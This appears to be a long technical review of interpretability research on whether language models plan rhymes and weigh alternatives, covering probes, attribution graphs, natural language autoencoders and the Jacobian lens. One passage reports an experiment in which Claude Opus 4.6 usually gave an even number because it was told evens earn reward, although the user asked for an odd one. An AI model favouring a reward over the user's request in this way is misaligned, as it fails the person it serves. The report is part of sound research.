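The hidden states at the break are thus about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. They mostly contain subject matter. A language model acting as judge rated 76% of the texts from the linear map as at least related in subject to the real paragraph. Only 3% shared details backed by supporting facts, compared with 17% of the texts that began with the real first five tokens. The original prompts gave a title and a rough list of topics, so some of the match in subject may come from the prompt rather than from a plan for the next paragraph.

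A second experiment, with Gemma 2 9B, addresses part of this problem. Pochinkov and colleagues used pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted hidden states from positions around the break. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The signal was therefore specific to the coming paragraph and appeared only when that paragraph was about to begin.

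Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a complex enough probe could infer plans that are not in the hidden states. They score each decoded text against only the paragraph the model wrote, so their scoring does not test for other paragraphs the model might have written.

### Predicting a distribution over answers

Dong and colleagues suggested that a probe could predict the whole distribution of outcomes that a model produces under random sampling, but left this to later work. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained such a probe on Llama 3.2 3B as it reasoned through multiple-choice problems.

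They obtained the distribution with a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At token t of a written solution, the method considers each likely token w, including those that the model did not pick. It has the model finish the solution several times from each one and records the final answers. The probability of ending at answer a is then

oₜ(a) = Σ p(w | text so far) × (share of continuations after w that end in a),

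where the sum runs over the tokens w. In a problem about the sale of a book, the probability moved abruptly at the word "loss", the 114th token of the solution, from the correct answer of a 3% profit towards a 3% loss. Analysing a single solution in this way takes millions of generated tokens, which is one reason to look for a shortcut through the hidden states.

The probe of Zur and colleagues is linear, and its target is the full distribution oₜ. If q(a) is the probability that the probe gives to answer a, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

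Σ oₜ(a) log(oₜ(a) / q(a)),

which is zero when the two distributions match. For a sense of scale, if two answers have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, predicting 80% and 20% gives a loss of 0.10, and predicting 85% and 15% gives 0.18. Averaged over ten algebra problems, the results were:

| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
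| Probe on Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B's own hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |

Gemma provides the most useful baseline. It was given the same text as Llama, so its hidden states contain what another model can infer from the solution so far, but nothing specific to Llama. The Gemma probe's loss of 0.19 shows that most of the predictable information was already in the text. The loss falls to 0.11 with Llama's hidden states, which suggests that they contain something more about Llama's own possible answers. However, Gemma is the smaller model, so the difference might only mean that Gemma represents the text less well. Swapping the roles, with Gemma's answers as the target, would help separate these explanations.

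Zur and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different tokens from the same solutions. Because oₜ can stay fairly level between sudden shifts, a probe could do well just by identifying which part of a solution a token came from. This would lower the loss for both models, so it casts more doubt on the absolute losses than on the difference between the models.

This probing result comes closest to showing several candidates at once, because an accurate prediction has to include answers the model does not go on to give. But the loss combines all the answers into one number. A probe could do fairly well by predicting the leading answer and its probability, then dividing the remaining probability among the other answers in a fixed way. Establishing the second rung, that one pass carries several candidates, would require scoring the runner-up separately and showing that the probe identifies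 it better than the baseline does. The answers also come from a short list of options, unlike a poet's rhyme words.

Zur and colleagues looked for a causal link by steering the model towards a chosen answer. They averaged the hidden states for 500 solutions that reached the answer, subtracted the average for 500 that did not, and added the difference at every token from t onwards. In the book problem, steering towards the profit answer worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Success correlated with the original probability of the answer, at 0.57 in this problem and 0.64 on average across four problems. They conclude that steering works best while the model still has alternatives.

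The additive null model, in which candidates affect one another only through the final softmax, predicts a similar pattern. If steering always raises an answer's score by 1, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, while an answer at 1% rises only to 2.7%. The same increase in score therefore adds much more probability to an answer that was already fairly likely, even if no hidden state represents the alternatives as such.

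In 2026, researchers extended the idea of an answer distribution, mostly by studying how it changes over a chain of reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) formally defines it as a sum over all possible continuations, so the distribution exists regardless of what the hidden states contain. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) estimates the model's current answer with less computation, by interrupting its reasoning with "So the final answer is" and recording the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there, which can differ from the answer it would reach after more reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains probes on hidden states throughout the reasoning, but to forecast the model's actual final output, which is a single outcome rather than a distribution.

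### Reading a probe's top five

A probe trained on single words still ranks the whole vocabulary, and it is tempting to treat the top five words as five candidates. The training objective shows why this can be wrong. Suppose that the network computes only the rhyme sound at the line break, so that the relevant part of the hidden state is the same for every line that calls for a rhyme with "grab it". In the training data, such lines end in "rabbit" 60% of the time and in "habit" 40% of the time. If the probe gives "rabbit" a probability of q and "habit" the rest, its average loss is

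−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probe to rank both words highly, at 60% and 40%, although the hidden state contains neither. The link between the sound and the two words is in the probe's own weights.

A more informative test checks whether the ranking changes from one prompt to the next as the model's behaviour does. A researcher could take many first lines with the same rhyme, sample the second line repeatedly for each, and record how often it ends in "rabbit" or "habit". If the probe divided its probability between the two words in line with those frequencies, the hidden state would have to contain more than the rhyme sound. The extra information might still be only the poem's topic, from which the probe could learn that "rabbit" suits a garden. This test therefore also needs a baseline with access to the text, such as another model's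 hidden states.

Sion uses the board game Othello to make a related distinction. Earlier research found that a model trained on Othello moves represents the current board. This is different from representing the positions that could follow from moves the model does not choose. A flexible probe could work out the legal moves from the represented board, so its success would not show that the network had worked them out.

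Using a set or a distribution as the target reduces the ambiguity, because the probe then has to predict the alternatives on each prompt. Path-finding problems with several correct routes provide such sets, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used these problems to test for branch awareness.

Even if a probe could read "rabbit" and "habit" perfectly from a hidden state, that would not show whether the network used either word. *Where's the Plan?* found that rhyme information could be read from the hidden states at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing those states had almost no effect on the rhyme.

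## Feature tracing in one poem: "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

While probing starts from a hidden state and looks for a later word, Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" at the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet and traced its score back through the network to find what had raised it. They then altered the parts of the computation that had raised the score in the running model and checked whether the line changed.

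### A readable substitute for the network

A single unit in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so tracing a word back to individual units explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer from units that are easier to interpret. These units are the features. Each one reads the hidden state at a single layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If **x**ₗ is the hidden state at layer l, the activations of the features there are

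**a**ₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ**x**ₗ),

where Eₗ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimated MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from the features in every layer k up to l:

**ŷ**ₗ = Σ Dₖₗ**a**ₖ,

where the matrices Dₖₗ are also learned. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, plus a penalty for active features. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, an average of 235 were active at each token. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so a good part of the network's activity remained outside the features.

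A feature label such as "rabbit" is a person's summary of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens whose scores it raises.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which only roughly approximates the original. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding whatever the transcoder missed as fixed "error nodes" and holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but it may compute them differently.

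With attention and normalisation fixed, the influences of features on one another simply add. If aₛ is the activation of feature s and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to feature t, the edge from s to t is

A(s→t) = aₛwₛₜ,

and the input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of all the edges that reach it. An attribution graph is the map of these edges, from the tokens of the prompt to the logit of the output token. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential part. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

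Candidates could compete through the output softmax, the attention softmax, normalisation or learned inhibition. An attribution graph can show only learned inhibition, as an edge with a negative value, because the graph ends at the logits and treats attention and normalisation as constants.

Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers test it on the model itself. They multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor, calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold the outputs at those values, and let the later layers run normally. Within that range, the transcoder's own weights determine the direct effects on other features, so a match between those effects and the graph doesn't test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the model's actual output, which doesn't have this problem.

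### The circuit behind "rabbit"

The researchers at Anthropic had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected two parallel paths that met at the end of the line, one making sure that the last word made sense and the other that it rhymed. Instead, they found that important parts of the circuit were located at the line break:

1. Features active on "it", at the end of "grab it", activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
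2. The rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token.
3. These candidate features have positive edges to a group of "say rabbit" features at the position just before the last word.
4. The "say rabbit" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

Other groups of features promote sounds from earlier in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

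Step 3 is odd if the two words compete. Lindsey and colleagues describe the candidates as a group with positive edges to "say rabbit", so the "habit" features appear to promote "rabbit" too. If they suppressed it, we would expect a negative edge. One possible reason for a positive edge is that the words sound so alike that features for either one promote their shared ending. The group's edge could also be positive even if one feature in the group has a negative effect, since an edge between two groups is a weighted average.

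Lindsey and colleagues describe no positive or negative edge between the "rabbit" and "habit" features, although the method can reveal negative edges between competing answers. When the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to basketball raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". This is close to a comparison between the answers, because the strength of one changes the score of the other before the final softmax. It could also be a side effect of overlapping directions.

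Still, the lack of a reported edge is weak evidence that no inhibition took place. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it would omit a third rhyme that "rabbit" had completely suppressed. Researchers can find such cases by comparing prompts. For example, they compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on features active in at least one of the two, and found that features for familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for declining to answer.

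The "habit" features were active, so a negative edge into them could have appeared in the full graph. But the researchers computed this graph backwards from "rabbit", and pruning ranks each edge by its influence on that output. An edge that weakened "habit" would rank low unless "habit" strongly influenced "rabbit".

The cross-layer design could also hide competition that develops gradually. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, and this interaction disappeared from the graph. If "rabbit" and "habit" weakened each other over several layers, that interaction could also be missing from the graph.

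Lindsey and colleagues found one feature that becomes active in a late layer when "rabbit" is the likely next word. It lowers the score of "rabbit" and raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". They found a similar feature for "Austin" in a question about state capitals, and suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. They do not link the "rabbit" feature to "habit".

### What changed when the researchers intervened

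Lindsey and colleagues first intervened at the line break, where they suppressed the features for planned words and for the rhyme sound, and injected other words and rhymes. They measured the probability of the last word and found that these changes strongly affected it. When they suppressed "rabbit", "habit" replaced it as the last word.

To find out where the plan was stored, the researchers repeated one intervention at each position. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green", a planned-word feature from a different poem. This changed the last word only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at that position, so suppressing them elsewhere removed nothing. The "green" injection is more informative because the researchers could add that feature anywhere, and it still had no effect at other positions.

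Ameisen and colleagues keep attention weights fixed at their original values during interventions, so a word injected at another position can affect the end of the line only if attention was already carrying information from there. The result is good evidence that the model looks up the ending at the newline, but it does not rule out that the model could have stored a plan elsewhere.

To test for backward planning, the researchers computed a second attribution graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. The early representation therefore affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

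The researchers then had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times for each intervention to estimate how often each last word occurred. With that many samples, chance variation in an estimated probability is at most about four percentage points either way. The estimates are precise for this couplet but don't cover other poems.

For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 if each word went into every poem. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", the model originally ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word also overrode the rhyme. One line listed among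 the successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature carries some of the word's meaning, not only its spelling or sound.

These poems show that a word-specific signal at the line break can control how a line ends, but not how often the model produces such a signal on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have no features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

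Features may be missing or fragmented. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A planned word could likewise be split among features that nobody has recognised as representing it.

### A switch without weighing

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was "considering multiple alternatives" and that nudging it towards one or the other changed its behaviour. In their list of open questions, they claim more narrowly that it appears to hold alternative plans in parallel as several active features. The experiments support the narrower claim better, because the additive null model, in which candidates affect one another only through the final softmax, also predicts that suppressing "rabbit" will lead to "habit" replacing it.

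The strength of the intervention can determine whether the output switches from "rabbit" to "habit". Setting the planned-word features to zero is often not enough, so the researchers commonly set them to a negative multiple of their original value. Suppose "rabbit" has a score of 3, of which 2 comes from these features, and "habit" has a score of 0.5. Setting the features to zero lowers "rabbit" to 1, which is still higher than "habit". Reversing their sign lowers "rabbit" to −1, so "habit" now scores higher even though its own score has not changed.

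Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting them to zero leaves some of the "rabbit" signal in place. They also often inject features at activations well above the usual range, which could put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. However, the altered line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", is grammatical, fits the first line and keeps the rhyme, which is evidence that the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

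The evidence that "habit" could influence the line is less direct than the evidence for "rabbit". After "rabbit" was suppressed, the "habit" features at the line break may have shaped the line. Alternatively, the rhyme features may have remained and led the model to "habit" only when it reached the last word. The second explanation is plausible because Nainani and colleagues found that the much smaller Gemma 2 2B ended the same couplet with "habit" without any early signal that met their criteria for planning. An experimenter could test the two explanations by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" together without injecting anything else. If the line then ended in "habit" much less often than when only "rabbit" was suppressed, the early "habit" features probably contributed to that ending. The position test suppressed both words, but it also injected "green".

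To test whether the model compares the candidates, an experimenter would need to suppress the "rabbit" features and measure how active the "habit" features are in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of measurement in a different case study, in which the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. For the poem, they mainly report word probabilities and the wording of the line, both of which can change without any interaction between the candidates.

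### Active features that do nothing

Apart from the question of rivalry, a feature can be active without affecting the answer. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were active on the same token when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted tokens related to "green". Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

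The two features had different connections. The one that mattered fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed mainly into features for hex codes, which specify colours in web pages using six characters. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

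The researchers then tested whether such connections help predict which feature matters. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where only one feature in each group changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the correct one from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Random ranking would average 0.5.

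| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and the features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Adding information about connections improved it, but even with all the information, the correct feature was often not ranked first. The sample is small, and the features in each group represented similar things, whereas "rabbit" and "habit" are different words. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude that "habit" was a candidate just because a "habit" feature was active.

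The measure of connection can also miss inhibition between features for rival words. It multiplies the weight between two features by a statistic of how strongly they are active together. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, that statistic is close to zero, and the inhibitory connection drops out of the ranking. Ameisen and colleagues point out this problem.

### Attention and the limits of a single graph

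The graph shows information moving from the newline to the end of the line, but not why attention reads from the newline. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to address this. The query and key that produce an attention score are each approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, plus some bias and error terms.

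The researchers applied this method to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "correct answer" features on one option drew attention to it. When the researchers suppressed these features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, the model's answer shifted. Options at different positions can therefore compete for attention, whereas "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the same position, the newline.

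The extended method still does not automatically explain the competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can list features that reduce attention to a position, but they have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a tool for studying attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects rhyme sounds with line breaks. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Its query responds to the sound at the end of the current line, and its key responds to a newline that follows an "ee" sound. The head copies the newline, which helps the model predict that the line is about to end, but this does not explain how the model retrieves "rabbit".

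Rhyme features are also hard to interpret. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe how models choose a word that rhymes with "bent" in a joint review of attribution graphs. The graphs contain features for words that end in "-ent", but also for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The models may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces. It is similarly unclear how to separate rhyme features from word features in the couplet, although the change from "rabbit" to "habit" shows that the researchers could suppress one word without removing the rhyme.

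The review also compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one input. Such a graph does not establish a general procedure for writing couplets. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from these successes. They present the cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts and do not estimate how common it is.

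The evidence for the detailed circuit therefore comes mainly from one couplet, in a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers have since tested the same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different kind of readout.

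## Word readouts from later Claude models

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English, whereas someone has to interpret a feature before it means anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and tried it on the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6.

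### From a hidden state to a description and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a hidden state **h** in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces R(z), an estimate of the hidden state. Training lowers the average squared distance between the original and the estimate,

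‖**h** − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. Each description receives a reward of −‖**h** − R(z)‖², and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average hidden state and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed 20 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states.

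The reward doesn't require descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read an unfinished passage and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The prompt encouraged Opus to give examples and to use words like "often" wherever the model would be uncertain. After this stage alone, the models explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the style of the summaries survived the later training. If a description offers two possible endings for a line, that format may therefore come from the summaries as well as the hidden state.

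### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers read Opus 4.6 at the newline after "grab it", at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The published description contains "rabbit" thirteen times and "habit" twice. One "habit" is in an imagined line that ends in "rabbit", "For that is the habit of a rabbit". The other is the ending of the fragment "That silly habit", which appears next to "He was a hungry rabbit" in a list of possible completions.

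The same two words that Lindsey and colleagues found as features in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore also appear in a later model's readouts, which come from a quite different method. But the counts are a poor measure of strength, because a reconstructor may need a word only once, and the verbaliser can repeat it with little penalty.

To test whether the description had anything to do with the rhyme, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout, and left the rest alone. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

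**Δ** = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then added this direction to the hidden state at the newline, and nowhere else:

**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖,

where α sets the strength relative to the length of **h**. At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings, at roughly equal rates. One edited completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

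Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method worked about 50% of the time. Even at the higher strengths, fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some of the text became incoherent. One sample ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may reproduce it poorly.

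Even so, the equal rates imply that the choice between "mouse" and "house" was still open at the newline, and that the random sampling of later tokens could settle it either way. Changing one vector at one position made both words common endings. If the altered vector had committed the model to one of them, nearly all the successful samples would have ended in that word.

Because "mouse" and "house" rhyme, the edit may have put only the sound "-ouse" into the vector, rather than two words, and left the model to find a word with that sound at the end of the line. This explanation has some support, because the edited description contained "mouse" far more often than "house", yet the two endings were about equally common. An experimenter could test it by replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with words that do not rhyme with each other. If both still appeared as endings, a single rhyme sound could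 not be responsible.

Whichever account is right, the experiment does not show whether the network compares candidate words with each other. Two words with similar scores would also appear at similar rates under the additive null model. The researchers counted endings but did not measure whether a stronger "mouse" made "house" weaker inside the network.

The researchers also tried a more drastic intervention, replacing the hidden state at the newline with the reconstruction from the edited description instead of adding a direction. In Opus 4.6, this left the rhyme unchanged. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, it consistently produced "mouse" rather than a mix of "mouse" and "house". The choice of layer evidently matters a great deal.

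The whole effect may also have a simpler explanation. Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the reconstructor may have produced a direction that promotes "mouse" anywhere, whether or not the model uses that direction for planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and respond with another case. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more frequent than steering in a random direction did. This edit did not work by inserting the answer, so a description can at least sometimes capture a belief that influences the output, though the simpler explanation may still hold for the poem.

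### Invented details and good guesses

The description of the couplet also contains false claims. It gives the last token before the newline as "rabbit", although the line ends in "grab it". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, points out the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. It advises reading descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims.

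That advice is based on an analysis of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the passages. Claims about a passage's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These results all concern claims about the input, and nobody has a set of correct answers for checking claims about what the model plans to write.

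In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one would expect it to fall as reconstruction improved, since false claims contribute less to reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Its alternative method, Flow-NLA, limited that rise and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

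For the couplet, a good guess by the verbaliser is a bigger danger than an invented detail such as the jacket. Anyone who knows that a comic line about a carrot ends in "grab it" can think of "rabbit" and "habit", and so can the verbaliser, which is a copy of Opus 4.6. If the hidden state contained only the carrot, the verse form and the rhyme sound, the verbaliser could work out both words and write them down, and the reconstructor could turn them back into the sound. The reconstruction would be accurate even though neither word had been in the hidden state. A linear probe can mislead in the same way, but a full language model is far more capable of inferring words that the hidden state doesn't contain.

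Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state, not that it describes the state correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same states better. He took the retrieval score mostly as confirmation that converting states to text and back worked.

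The two models could also reconstruct well without describing anything if they shared a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) goes further by judging each claim separately and comparing the jointly trained reconstructor's score with that of an independent one. The same approach would suit the couplet. The case for a separate "habit" signal would be stronger if deleting only "habit" from the description noticeably lowered an independent reconstructor's score and replacing the word with another rhyme did not restore it.

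### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does not use a second language model, so it has much less room for invention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the source of the citrus example, derives it from the model's own response to small changes. Nudge the hidden state at position t and layer l, and the final hidden states at that position and all later ones shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of those shifts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it:

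Jₗ = average of ∂**h**(final layer, t′) / ∂**h**(layer l, t),

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W norm(Jₗ**h**)),

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the vector. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary by how strongly the hidden state would, on average, dispose the model to say each token at some point. Because the average runs over later positions, a word due at the end of a line can rank highly at its beginning. For the same reason, the ranking does not reveal when the word is due.

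An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, which is equivalent to replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix. This works in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, where the network uses different coordinates. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. This training makes it poorly suited to finding plans, because the map learns to predict the next token. At the line break of a couplet, for example, it outputs whitespace. In a comparison on couplets with known planned words, the tuned lens recovered almost none of them, while the J-lens did substantially better than the logit lens.

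The J-lens also supplies a way to intervene. Each token has a direction in the hidden state, given by its row of WJₗ. To exchange a source word s for a target word t, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

**c** = V⁺**h**,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the pair of strengths that best fits the hidden state. They swap the two strengths and write them back, leaving everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged.

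The swap handles overlap between two words better than the ranking does. Suppose a hidden state contains "fight" at strength 2 and "light" at 0.5, along directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3, and nothing else relevant. The ranking uses dot products, so interference from "fight" raises the reading for "light" to 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. The swap's pseudoinverse fits both words jointly and recovers the original strengths, 2 and 0.5.

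### A ranking of ten options

In the J-lens experiment that is most informative about runner-up candidates, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport or a country, and then to name it in one word. At the token just before the name, they compared the lens's ranking of ten possible answers with the ranking from the model's own output scores. Across fourteen categories, the two rankings were typically highly correlated, and the correlation grew in later layers.

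This goes beyond the probe of Zur and colleagues because it depends on the order of the whole set of answers. Their probe's loss could be low even if it had identified only the leading answer. The middle layers evidently support several specific answers to different degrees before the output step.

However, the answer is the next token, so any language model must produce scores for all the sports at that point, and a lens built from effects on output scores should find them before the final layer. The experiment shows a distribution forming over the layers, which can happen by addition alone. A smaller test of later answers used seven prompts in which the user asked the model to think of an answer and not reveal it yet. While a production Claude model was still reading the request, the answer it would eventually give was already at or near the top of the lens readout. The test tracked only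 that answer, so it doesn't show whether the model also held alternatives at that point.

The researchers also swapped the chosen item for another from the same category that had not been among the model's ten most likely outputs. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", for example, the model named rugby. Such swaps brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88% of trials, so a word's direction can affect the output even when the word was not a likely answer beforehand.

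In another task, only one of two options was strongly present. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. It also named both strategies, repeating the choice and switching. At the end of the prompt, words such as "repeat" ranked highly in the lens readout for the happy version, and words such as "switch" ranked highly for the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" representations reversed the model's choice. The model had apparently chosen a strategy by the layers where the lens was readable, with little trace left of the other strategy.

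### Swapping "fight" for "light"

In a test with verse, the researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the next line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

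This is backward planning in the sense of Hanna and Ameisen. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, gives the same interpretation, that the model represents the coming rhyme and computes which word would naturally precede it.

But the researchers applied the swap at every token position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". The result therefore fits a plan that formed at the line break, but also one that the model recomputed or strengthened just before it was needed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers had intervened at one position at a time and found that only the newline mattered. As with the injected "green" in Haiku, the researchers chose the new word, so the swap is little evidence that "light" had been a candidate.

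*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the reviewer's team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over 25 passages. Their attempts at the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, so the couplet result has so far been shown only in Claude. The review suggests experimenter error or the weaker model as plausible reasons, and predicts that any J-lens will miss some concepts and produce false positives. It also argues that this noise does more damage in interventions than in readings, because an imperfect direction injects its errors along with the concept. A forum post, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, reports no success on a much older and smaller model.

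The reviewer's team found something different at line breaks in verse. After "the drummer boy marched in line," the lens on Qwen surfaced Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". Steering against those tokens made the model less likely to recognise what kind of text it was continuing, and in one hand-picked example it stopped rhyming. At least some of the computation at a line break seems to establish that the text is a poem, before any particular rhyme is considered.

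### About twenty-five words at a time

The J-lens always returns a ranked list of words, even when the hidden state contains little, so the researchers needed another way to count the active words. They approximated each hidden state as a sum of K word directions with positive weights, and increased K until adding another word improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they typically found about 25 active words, whose directions together accounted for no more than 10% of the variance.

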